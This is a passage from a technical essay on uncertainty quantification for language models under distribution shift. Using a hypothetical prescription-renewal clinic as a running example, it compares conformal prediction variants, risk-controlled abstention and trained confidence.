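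Sometimes the operator knows which groups of cases exist but not how common each will be. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new input belongs to each group. For any threshold, they compute the share of each group's calibration scores that falls below it and average these shares, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. They use the lowest threshold at which this average reaches the target. A request that is 90% likely to come from a nursing home gets a threshold based mainly on nursing-home cases, even if it is the first request of the day.

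The proof allows for an imperfect classifier, as long as, in every mix of groups the system might meet, inputs that receive the same group probabilities come from the groups in those proportions. A second version averages the probabilities over a batch of new inputs and needs only that average to be right. In a test on 26 groups of images with a 95% target, both versions maintained coverage across 100 different mixes, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some. Calibrating for the hardest group also maintained coverage, but its prediction sets were much too conservative.

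A third version uses no group labels and relies instead on the calibration images most similar to the new one. It reached the target for most of the mixes, though there is no proof that it will in general. Wang, Bakman and colleagues also adapted it to flag a Llama model's false answers to trivia and maths questions. As the mix of questions changed, the share of false answers it caught stayed closer to the target than with a single fixed threshold. All the mixes consisted of groups already in the calibration data, so these results don't show what would happen with a new kind of patient.

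The clinic probably wants more than coverage. It may want at most 10% of its unsupervised decisions to be wrong, and at least half of all requests to go through without a physician. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certify or Refuse* that under covariate shift, no procedure can in general guarantee both if the operator knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, however much data the procedure has. Guaranteeing both becomes possible if the operator knows the ratio, or can divide inputs in advance into groups within which it is constant.

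Their procedure either certifies both promises or issues no certificate. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates when it had the true ratio and only eight when it had to estimate the ratio, and none was wrong. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it issued no certificate. An operator can respond to that result by keeping physicians on every case, and trained confidence offers no equivalent. Still, the low count with estimated ratios suggests that an operator who must estimate the shift will often have no guarantee.

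### Fixed weights and unknown changes

None of these methods protects the clinic against concept shift, such as a new safety warning about a drug. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues allow for such changes with nonexchangeable conformal prediction. The operator chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, without looking at the data, and gives higher weights to cases likely to resemble the new one, such as recent cases. The infinite score always has a weight of 1 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

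The method does not promise full coverage after a shift. It puts a limit on the loss:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (*v*₁*d*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*d*ₙ)

Here *v*ᵢ is the rescaled weight of calibration case *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all the scores before and after swapping that case with the new one. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Under exchangeability all the distances are 0, and the ordinary guarantee holds. Because the distances depend only on the scores, a change in the patients that doesn't affect how well the model performs does not reduce coverage.

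Setting all the weights to 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction, so the same formula limits the coverage the uncorrected method can lose. A small change in the distribution of scores can cause only a small loss, which supports the view that conformal methods degrade gradually.

Suppose the clinic multiplies a case's weight by 0.99 for every case that has arrived since. If a safety warning changed the right answers *k* cases ago, Barber and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ. That limit is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and five after 300. Immediately after the warning it is 100 points, so there is no guarantee. The clinic could discount old cases faster, with a factor of 0.95. The limit would then fall to 0.6 points after 100 cases, but over a long record about 5% of the weight would end up on infinity, which makes the sets larger. With any factor below 0.9,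 that share would exceed 10%, and a 90% target would produce sets that contain every answer.

Barber and colleagues tested weights with a factor of 0.99 on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of the outcomes, against a target of 90%, while the weighted intervals covered 89.0%. When the prediction model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. All the methods covered close to 90% of the outcomes on a randomly shuffled copy of the data, which confirms that change over time had caused the loss of coverage.

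Unlike badly estimated density ratios, fixed weights never reduce coverage below the target when no shift has occurred. But the clinic cannot compute the limit on the loss of coverage, because the distances depend on scores for the new cases, which require the right answers. Barber and colleagues suggest using the method where an operator has at least a qualitative idea of how the data change. They add that if the new cases are nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

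### Learning from each answer

If the right answer becomes known after every case, the clinic needs no assumption about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level used to build the sets according to whether the last set contained the right answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

In this formula, α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level used for case *t*, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The level stays steady over time only if the sets miss the right answer in one case out of ten.

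If the level falls below 0, the method returns every answer. The next set cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, which brings it back down. The level can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Its total movement over *T* cases is also γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses. Since the movement is limited, so is the difference:

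|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (*T*γ)

With a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.91/(0.01*T*), or 91/*T*. After 1,000 cases the limit is 0.091, so the miss rate is between 0.9% and 19.1%. After 10,000 cases the limit is 0.0091, so the miss rate is between 9.1% and 10.9%. The limit holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen to make the method fail.

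The step size determines how fast the method reacts. At 0.01, twelve misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to below 0, and the clinic then escalates everything. A larger step would react sooner, but the sets would swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès also bounded how far coverage could be from the target at individual times, but only under assumptions that included a known rate of change. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes these assumptions, and its method adapts to changes in the speed of the shift.

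Stock prices suit the method because the next day's price supplies the label. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a step size of 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. The adaptive method kept coverage over two-year windows close to the target for all 12. With a fixed error level, coverage was at times far from the target for several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

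The clinic's position is less favourable. Like ordinary coverage, a long-run average can hide poor results for one group, such as nursing-home residents. In principle, a method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise would also achieve 90% coverage. If labels come only from escalated requests, the update also has no data on wrong automatic approvals, the errors that matter most. Reviewing a random sample of approvals would help, but the proof above assumes a label for every case.

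### Text prompts and DS-CP

Weighted conformal prediction is hard to apply to language models because prompts differ in too many ways for anyone to estimate a density ratio for them directly. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026, ICML) proposes DS-CP, which estimates the ratio from a summary of each prompt. DS-CP needs labelled calibration prompts and a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new domain.

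An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers (384 in the main experiments), so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier then learns to distinguish the embeddings of the calibration prompts from those of the new batch, and its odds give an estimated density ratio *ŵ*ᵢ for each calibration prompt.

Up to this point, DS-CP is weighted conformal prediction applied to embeddings, and it would often be useless in this form. After a large shift, the classifier can easily tell the two sets of prompts apart. It gives a new prompt a far higher ratio than any calibration prompt, most of the weight goes to infinity, and the set contains every answer. DS-CP therefore replaces the new prompt's own ratio with a regularizer λ, which depends only on the calibration prompts:

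weight on calibration score *i* = *ŵ*ᵢ / (*ŵ*₁ + … + *ŵ*ₙ + λ)

weight on infinity = λ / (*ŵ*₁ + … + *ŵ*ₙ + λ)

The default λ is the largest calibration ratio. The threshold is the same for every prompt in the batch, so the operator computes it only once. If there is no shift and all the ratios are 1, the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The clinic example shows the effect of this change most clearly. The table gives the weight on infinity for a new nursing-home request when 80% of deployed requests come from nursing homes. The first two rows use the true ratios. The last row uses a classifier that has seen no nursing-home requests in the calibration data and whose probability is capped at 99%. With a 90% target, any weight above 10% produces a set that contains every answer.

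| Nursing-home requests among 100 calibration cases | Plain weighting | DS-CP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 29% | 29% |
| 0 | 83% | 1.0% |

Plain weighting and DS-CP agree when there are 20 relevant examples, and also when there are two. When there are none, plain weighting returns every answer, while DS-CP uses the same threshold as a clinic that made no correction. DS-CP's sets stay informative, but they are based entirely on city patients.

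With the default λ, DS-CP becomes more conservative when a few calibration prompts outweigh the rest. Uniformly low weights do not have this effect, contrary to what Lin, Li and colleagues write, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves their shares unchanged. They prove that the weight on infinity lies between 1/(*m* + 1) and 1/(√*m* + 1), where *m* is the effective sample size. With a 90% target, DS-CP must therefore return every answer when *m* is below 9, and its threshold is always finite when *m* is 81 or more. Real prompts do not fall into two neat groups, so the jump in the table would usually be less abrupt. But a short list of answers from DS-CP is not evidence that the calibration data contained anything similar to the prompt.

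The cost of the regularizer is a possible loss of coverage. If λ is at least as large as every calibration ratio, DS-CP has a guarantee of the same form as Barber and colleagues' and allows the weights to depend on the prompts:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − *E*[*π*₁*D*₁ + … + *π*ₙ*D*ₙ]

Here *E* is an average and *π*ᵢ is the weight on calibration score *i*. *D*ᵢ is the total variation distance, given the estimated weights, between the scores before and after swapping case *i* with the new case. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most the same sum plus the average weight on infinity.

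Lin, Li and colleagues also show when the loss should be small. Under some independence conditions, if the distribution of scores changes smoothly from one embedding to the next, the loss is at most 2*L* times the weighted average distance between the calibration embeddings and the new one, where *L* measures how quickly the scores can change. The clinic could measure the distances between embeddings, but it could not find *L* without correct answers from the new domain. *L* may well be large, because two renewal requests that differ only in a kidney test result might have almost identical embeddings even though one should be approved and the other refused.

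An operator can choose a different λ. Lin, Li and colleagues tested multiples of the default from 0 to 5 and found that values below the default risked too little coverage, while values above it added little coverage and made the sets much larger. The default raised median coverage on unfamiliar subjects for all 16 models tested, but one can't tell from the theory whether a particular clinic would see the same benefit. Checking would take labelled requests from the nursing homes, and with 99 of those, the clinic could run split conformal prediction on nursing-home cases alone and would not need the weights.

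## The case for combining the two

Training and conformal methods can also do different jobs in one system. The model states its confidence in each draft, and a conformal procedure uses labelled cases to decide how high that confidence must be before the system may act. Because the procedure sets this threshold from observed errors, training only has to teach the model to give sound drafts higher confidence than shaky ones. This division fits the 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that their model's ranking of its answers held up better under a change of subject than its calibration did.

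### Setting the cut-off

Prediction sets are awkward for open-ended text. A clinic can list three possible decisions on a renewal request, but not every acceptable letter explaining the decision to the patient. Conformal risk control does not need such a list. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the conformal guarantee from coverage to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this to free text, using a loss of 1 if the model answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the cut-off for answering only turns answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss.

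Their procedure, conformal abstention, needs *n* labelled questions. The model answers each one and gets a confidence score, and a matching rule decides whether the answer agrees with the reference. The operator then chooses the lowest cut-off at which

(wrong answers at or above the cut-off + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted chance that the system acts and is wrong. The extra 1 counts the new case as an error in advance. Suppose the operator already knew how the new case would turn out, and chose the lowest cut-off at which wrong actions made up at most α of all *n* + 1 cases. That cut-off could not be higher than the one actually in use. Under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its chance of being a wrong action is at most α at that cut-off, and no greater at a higher one.

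Conformal methods can use any confidence score. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sampled several responses from Google's Gemini Pro and counted how many agreed with the chosen one, while *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses the vote among several chains of reasoning. A model's stated confidence could serve as the score too. The guarantee depends on the rule for deciding whether answers match, which for long answers in the Gemini Pro study was itself a prompt to a language model. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that write database queries, where the reported risk is determined by the choice of labels.

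### What better ranking buys

Suppose the clinic has 19 calibration requests, the model's draft is wrong on four of them, and α is 10%. The rule allows one wrong action, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. If the wrong drafts rank 4th, 8th, 12th and 16th from highest to lowest confidence, the system can act on only the first seven requests, because the eighth would be a second wrong action. If better training moves the wrong drafts to ranks 12, 16, 18 and 19, the system can act on the first 15.

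| Places of the wrong drafts | AUROC | Actions with 10% permitted | Wrong among those actions | Actions with 5% permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12, 16 | 0.50 | 7 of 19 | 1 in 7 | 3 of 19 |
| 12, 16, 18, 19 | 0.92 | 15 of 19 | 1 in 15 | 11 of 19 |

Calibration makes no difference here. If the model halved every confidence it stated, the cut-off would halve too, and the system would act on the same requests.

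### Two error rates

In both rows of the table, the system takes one wrong action in 19 requests, which is the rate that conformal abstention limits. But a patient who receives an automatic approval cares about the chance that it is wrong given that the system acted, which is one in seven in the first row and one in 15 in the second. The gap between these two rates grows as the system acts less often. In an example from *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model accepts ten of 100 queries and gets two wrong, which is 2% of all queries but 20% of the accepted ones. The paper uses the rate over all queries because it adds up across models that take turns at a query, so an operator can divide one error budget among them.

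The error rate among actions is harder to control because it can rise when the cut-off rises. In the first row, it rises from 14% to 25% as a higher cut-off reduces the number of actions from seven to four. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their original procedure can fail arbitrarily badly with losses that behave like this.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, found a way round the problem. The new procedure picks the lowest cut-off at which the observed error rate among actions is at most α, and the guarantee allows some slack for instability. If *K* is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking when the operator removes one case, the slack for α below one half is

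2(1 − α) × (average *K*) / (*n* + 1)

With α at 10%, 999 calibration cases and an average *K* of five, the slack is 0.9 percentage points. But the derivation bounds excess errors across all cases, so the slack should be divided by the share of cases on which the system acts, which the published formula doesn't do. If the system acts on half of them, the slack is 1.8 points. Good ranking helps again, because the error rate then crosses the limit quickly. If the rate stays near the limit over a long stretch of the ranking, removing one case can move the cut-off a long way.

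*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator fix the share of questions the model will answer, then uses Bayes' rule to set a lower limit on the share of those answers that are right. If the model is right on 60% of questions, and answering only half of them keeps 75% of its right answers, then about 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% of the answers it gives are right. The formula treats accuracy on the calibration set as exact, so the limit could be wrong if that set is small.

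The confidence score is based on how strongly the layers thought to store facts contribute to the model's internal representation, how far they rotate it, and whether the result points in the direction typical of right answers. A small trained classifier combines these signals with the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it writes. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across six datasets, against 0.50 to 0.70 when the model judged its own answers. When the model could abstain, 75.0% of the answers it gave were right on average.

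One error in four is far too many for a pharmacy, though the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison also gives the new score an advantage, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same datasets and the model's self-judgement was not. It does not show whether the score would beat confidence trained with RLCR, or keep its lead on a new subject.

### Agreement in place of labels

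Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested a two-stage system under distribution shift. Their method, BASC, doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the operator records whether the answers agree. A single record is weak evidence about its question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model would repeat its answer.

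BASC's first stage supplies a score, either the model's average token probability or the output of a small regression that predicts agreement from the model's internal state. The second stage uses separate calibration questions to fit a rising step function from the score to the rate of agreement. After calibration, the model answers each question only once. BASC produces a probability rather than a prediction set or a cut-off, but like conformal prediction, its guarantee holds for any score and any distribution. As the number of calibration questions grows, the average gap between confidence and the rate of agreement shrinks to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover correctness, so a model that reliably repeats a mistake will get high confidence for it.

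The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, so Zollo and colleagues measured calibration error in that setting. They calibrated on one group of languages and tested on another, and did the same with two mathematics datasets and with three question-answering datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over models.

| Confidence | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Questions, same dataset | Questions, new dataset | New languages |
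|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, without calibration training | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Token probabilities after the second stage | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned score after the second stage | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |

Recalibrated token probabilities matched or beat the learned score on familiar datasets but did worse on new ones, and in mathematics they were worse than the raw probabilities. The second stage had fitted a relation between score and agreement that did not hold on the new data. The learned score held up better under all three kinds of shift, though it was only slightly better than raw probabilities in mathematics. This supports the view that a combined system's performance under shift depends largely on its inner score.

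The clinic could refit BASC on nursing-home requests before a physician had reviewed any, because BASC needs no labels. Refitting would not help with a new safety warning, since a model without that information would probably give the same outdated answer twice.

### When no cut-off is good enough

Some targets are out of reach for every method of this kind. Suppose the model is wrong on a share μ of all cases, and the operator wants at most α of its actions to be wrong. If the system acts on a share *p*, errors among its actions make up at most α*p* of all cases, and the cases it passes on contribute at most 1 − *p*. So μ ≤ α*p* + 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

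share of cases escalated ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this limit as a test to run before any calibration. A 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 24% when extracting names from text, so it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% error target. It can reach that minimum only if its confidence scores rank its outputs perfectly by error. If the scores carry no information about error, the only safe rule is to abstain on every input.

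Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or stricter. The most successful of three statistical tests certified 80 of them. Most of those 80 involved easy tasks such as filling in structured data fields, where the average error was 3%. Merging several scores into one improved the ranking only slightly and certified nothing that a single score had not. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the minimum will be lower for stronger models because they make fewer errors.

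### False authority and the replies to it

Critics of the combination can point out that the conformal procedure still assumes exchangeability. Suppose nursing-home drafts get the same confidences as city drafts but are wrong three times as often. The cut-off stays the same and the rate of unsupervised errors triples, while the guaranteed rate in the clinic's paperwork is still 10%. Using the model's confidence alone with the same cut-off would let through just as many errors, but a physician may be quicker to doubt the model's own estimate than a number backed by a theorem.

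Kotte's results lend the objection some support. When a threshold calibrated on one dataset was applied to another, the error rate among the answers given exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. These shifts were severe, as the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new material. Even with a perfect ranking, they would have had to abstain on at least a third of it to meet the target.

One reply is to widen the safety margin. If new cases are independent of the calibration cases, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is *d*, the chance of acting wrongly can rise by at most *d*. A clinic that wants to keep that chance to 10% and is willing to assume *d* is at most 0.05 can calibrate for 5%. In the 19-request example, the system with good ranking would then act on 11 requests instead of 15, and the one with useless ranking on three instead of seven. Angelopoulos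 and colleagues prove a more general bound, but it adds up the distances for every calibration case, so 99 cases at a distance of 0.01 each would require a margin of 99 percentage points. The simpler margin is more practical, though the clinic has to guess *d* because measuring it requires labels from the nursing homes.

Adaptive conformal inference, another response to distribution shift, moves the threshold after each outcome. It did well in Kotte's tests when the shift was mild. When the shift was from the earlier to the later part of a dataset, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings, and the adaptive one missed it in only one. On the 16 abrupt transfers, the adaptive method failed as often as the fixed threshold at all seven step sizes.

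*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a stricter kind of updating for specialist models that keep learning after deployment. These models train by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. One hypothetical user is a hospital whose model changes every week and whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check of dosage, drug conflicts and citations.

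For each of 15 possible cut-offs, the method keeps a running bet that fewer than α of the actions at that cut-off are wrong. With α at 10% and a fixed bet size of 0.5, each right action multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If one action in ten is wrong, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Reaching that level is therefore good evidence that the cut-off is safe, and it takes at least 62 right actions in a row. The real method requires more because it tests 15 cut-offs at once, and it adjusts the size of each bet to the record so far. The system uses the most permissive cut-off that has passed, and abstains if none has.

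In 480 replayed streams of questions from eight benchmarks, the method never exceeded its permitted error rate, while the fixed-weight method of Barber and colleagues exceeded it in 142. At the limits Khosravi and Huo highlight, from 5% to 25%, the system acted on 53% of cases on average. The method also stayed within its limits in 100 streams from models that were still learning, though those limits ranged from 15% to 40%.

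The hardest tests reordered the questions to make each method fail. Conformal selective acting again had no violations in 160 streams, while adaptive conformal inference had 135. But conformal selective acting never acted in nine of the 16 settings, despite the paper's claim that it avoids such refusals everywhere. For a clinic, never acting is still better than repeatedly approving wrong answers. The tests changed only the order of familiar questions, and the theory requires a limit on how fast the error rate drifts, because after a sudden change, past answers can't guarantee that the next one is reliable.

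The method also needs the result of the check for every answer, including those the system withholds. If the result came at once, the hospital could block the answers that failed, so the method is most useful when checking is slow. Kotte proves that this requirement is unavoidable. If a procedure receives outcomes only for the cases on which it acts, and the shift can take any form, then any procedure that ever acts can be made to exceed its limit. To certify its cut-off this way, a clinic that reviews only escalated requests would also need a physician to review the automatic approvals, which is most of the work the system was meant to save.

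## Which assumptions each approach needs

When nobody checks every outcome, a system's reliability depends on an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. An invented example shows where the two approaches' assumptions differ. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. In the calibration data, 90% of the questions are easy and 10% are hard, but in deployment half are easy and half are hard. Nothing else changes at first, so this is pure covariate shift.

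### A new mix of familiar questions

The model's accuracy falls from 90.5% on the calibration mix to 72.5% in deployment. Suppose training has taught it to state 95% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Both numbers are still right after the shift, because neither depends on the proportion of easy and hard questions. If it had learned to state 90.5% every time, it would also be perfectly calibrated on the calibration mix, but it would be overconfident by 18 points in deployment.

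Ordinary conformal prediction has the same weakness as the model that always states 90.5%, because it sets one threshold for the whole calibration mix. If its prediction sets contain the right answer for 94% of easy questions and 54% of hard ones, coverage is 90% on the calibration mix and 74% in deployment.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore 90% coverage if the operator knows the density ratios, which are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for easy questions and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for hard ones. The weights raise the threshold and make the prediction sets larger. The sets might then cover 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones, an average of 90%.

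Weighting also reduces precision. Among 1,000 calibration questions, 900 have a weight of 0.556 and 100 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. With any one calibration set, coverage differs somewhat from the target. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that this error shrinks at the usual rate, where halving it takes four times as many examples, if and only if the average squared density ratio is finite. In the example that average is 2.78, and dividing 1,000 by it gives the same effective sample size of 360.

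Even 360 is too optimistic here. For a 90% target and a large number *m* of calibration questions, Pournaderi's result gives

variance of coverage ≈ *E*[*w*(*X*)(*C* − 0.9)²] / *m*

where *E* is an average over deployed questions, *w*(*X*) is the density ratio, and *C* is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A miss on a hard question adds 5 × 0.81 = 4.05 to the average, and a miss on an easy one only 0.45. Because most of the misses are on hard questions, coverage typically lands about 2.0 points from its target, as it would with roughly 230 unweighted examples. With 1,000 unweighted examples the figure would be 0.9 points.

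Estimated weights can work better than the true ones. If the calibration sample happens to contain 110 hard questions instead of 100, the true weights give them 53% of the total weight, while weights computed from the actual count give them exactly half. Pournaderi proves that estimating the ratio partly from the calibration inputs can reduce the variance if the model for the ratio has the right form. In the example, the variance falls by only about 5%.

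### A kind of question nobody has seen

Now suppose half of the questions in deployment are of a third kind that appeared in neither training nor calibration, and the model answers 20% of these correctly. The other half are split evenly between easy and hard questions.

The density ratio for the new kind of question would be 0.5 divided by zero, so it does not exist, and the weighted guarantee, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states it, does not apply. An operator who follows the weighting rule strictly will treat the missing ratio as infinite and return every possible answer for the new questions, which then all go to a person. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same convention when each kind of input has its own threshold, giving an infinite threshold to any kind with no calibration examples. Easy and hard questions keep their informative sets, because the ratio between their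 weights has not changed.

This protection works only if a person or a classifier recognises the questions as new. It would also escalate all of the new questions even if the model answered 99% of them correctly.

The trained model also outputs a confidence for the new questions, but it extrapolates that number from other kinds of question. If it treats the new questions as hard and outputs 50%, its ECE is 0.15, but a 90% cut-off still escalates all of them, and only 5% of the system's actions are wrong. If it treats them as easy and outputs 95%, the system acts on three-quarters of all questions and gets 55% of those wrong. The theory of training doesn't predict which will happen, so the operator has to measure it or guess.

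### Different right answers

Under concept shift, the questions stay the same but some of the right answers change. If this lowers accuracy on the hard questions to 20% in the even mix of easy and hard questions, the model will still state 50% confidence on the hard ones because it sees the same questions as before. Its stated confidence is then 30 points too high on half of its questions.

The density ratios do not help, because they compare only inputs, so they remain 0.556 and 5. The earlier 82% coverage of hard questions would result if the longer sets contained the right answer whenever the model's first choice was right, and 64% of the time when it was wrong. At those same rates, with the first choice right only 20% of the time, the sets cover 71% of the hard questions, and overall coverage drops from 90% to 85%.

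Better training on the old data would not solve the problem either. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the best prediction for the same input differs before and after such a change, so no single predictor can be best in both settings. The paper instead looks for features whose relation to the answer stays the same everywhere. A prescription-renewal system would have such a feature if it checked each drug against a current list of warnings instead of relying on which drugs physicians used to approve.

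Concept shift does not always lead to wrong actions. With a 90% cut-off, the system in the example already escalates every hard question, so the 30-point error causes no wrong actions. If accuracy on the easy questions fell to 50% instead, half of its actions would be wrong.

### Calibration on average and for each input

A model is calibrated for each input if the probability it states for each question is its true chance of being right on that question. Covariate shift cannot change this, because it only changes how often each question comes up. Calibration on average is weaker. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group in which 60% of people have cancer. The group could still consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If a hospital then receives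 mostly people from the second subgroup, 60% is far too high.

A low ECE on test data shows only that a model is calibrated on average. In the easy-and-hard example, both versions of the model have an ECE of zero before the shift.

| What the model states | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on easy questions, 50% on hard ones | 0 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.149 |
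| 90.5% every time | 0 | 0.18 | 0.086 | 0.232 |

The Brier score separates the versions before the shift. Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain why by splitting the score into calibration loss, irreducible loss from outcomes that are uncertain even when the true probabilities are known, and grouping loss, which arises when questions with different chances of success get the same confidence. Before the shift, the version that always states 90.5% has no calibration loss, an irreducible loss of 0.068 and a grouping loss of 0.018. But an operator with only that version sees just the total, 0.086, and cannot tell how much of it better confidence estimates would remove. After the shift, the version's calibration loss is 0.032 and its grouping loss is 0.051.

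The operator can measure part of the grouping loss by dividing answers with the same stated confidence into groups and comparing accuracy between the groups. A clinic could do this for approvals stated at 90%, by drug or by type of patient. The result is a lower bound because it misses differences within each group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language models, notably under distribution shift, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found a substantial amount in the confidence of large language models. Those models are old now, but the test is still worth running on new ones.

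The RLCR reward encourages calibration on each input because its expected value is highest when the model states the true probability, but the incentive to distinguish a rare kind of question is weak. When 10% of the training questions are hard, a model that gives easy and hard questions the same confidence loses 0.018 in average reward. When only 1% are hard, it loses 0.002. In the 1% case, the model would state about 94.5% confidence on every question and be overconfident by 22 points after a shift to an even mix. A developer who expects hard cases in deployment should therefore probably include many more of them in training than their current share would justify.

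### Why no guarantee can cover every input

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each input, instead of on average, unless its sets are uninformative. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets out this earlier result, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Conformal sets with such a guarantee would keep their coverage under any covariate shift, without requiring an estimate of the density ratio.

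The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* assumes that inputs are so varied that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, which is a reasonable approximation for long medical records. For any possible record and any decision, say "refuse", it compares the real world with a second world that is identical except that one case in a million is this exact record and the right decision for it is always "refuse". In the second world, a method with 90% coverage for each input must include "refuse" in the set for this record at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 calibration cases have at most a 0.1% chance of containing the special case, so the method almost always receives the same data in both worlds. It must therefore include "refuse" at least 89.9% of the time in the real world too. Making the special case ever rarer raises this minimum to 90%.

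The same argument applies to every record and every decision. If there are three possible decisions, each must appear in at least 90% of the sets, so a set is missing at most 0.3 decisions on average. Because a one-answer set is missing two, a system that acts only on one-answer sets could act on at most 15% of cases, no matter how good the model was or how easy the cases were.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to coverage within every group that makes up at least a given share of the population, but this hardly helps. To get 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, an operator can aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect no more than 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude solution when the answers are numbers.

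The problem remains even if we consider only covariate shifts. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) points out that coverage under every covariate shift would imply coverage for each input, because one possible shift is a deployment where a single input repeats.

Stated probabilities face a similar limit. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks how precisely data can determine the chance of a particular outcome for a new input, again without assumptions. If every answer has a 50% chance of being right, valid 90% confidence intervals for that chance must be at least 0.9 wide on average, out of a possible 1, however many labelled examples are available. If the chance is 95%, the minimum is 0.25. The intervals must be this wide because each question appears only once. In the 50% case, the data would look the same if half the questions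 were certain to produce right answers and the other half wrong ones, in a pattern too fine to detect. Test data alone therefore cannot establish that a model is calibrated for each input.

Despite these results, a model may well come close to calibration or coverage for each input, because similar questions usually have similar chances of success. But the results show that this would depend on an assumption of that kind, which trained confidence relies on implicitly and conformal prediction avoids by giving a weaker guarantee.

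Both approaches can do better for groups chosen in advance. If the operator in the example can label questions as easy or hard, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind. Each kind then has 90% coverage, and so does any mix of the two, without density ratios. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the idea from separate groups to a class of covariate shifts, and guarantees coverage under all of them at once.

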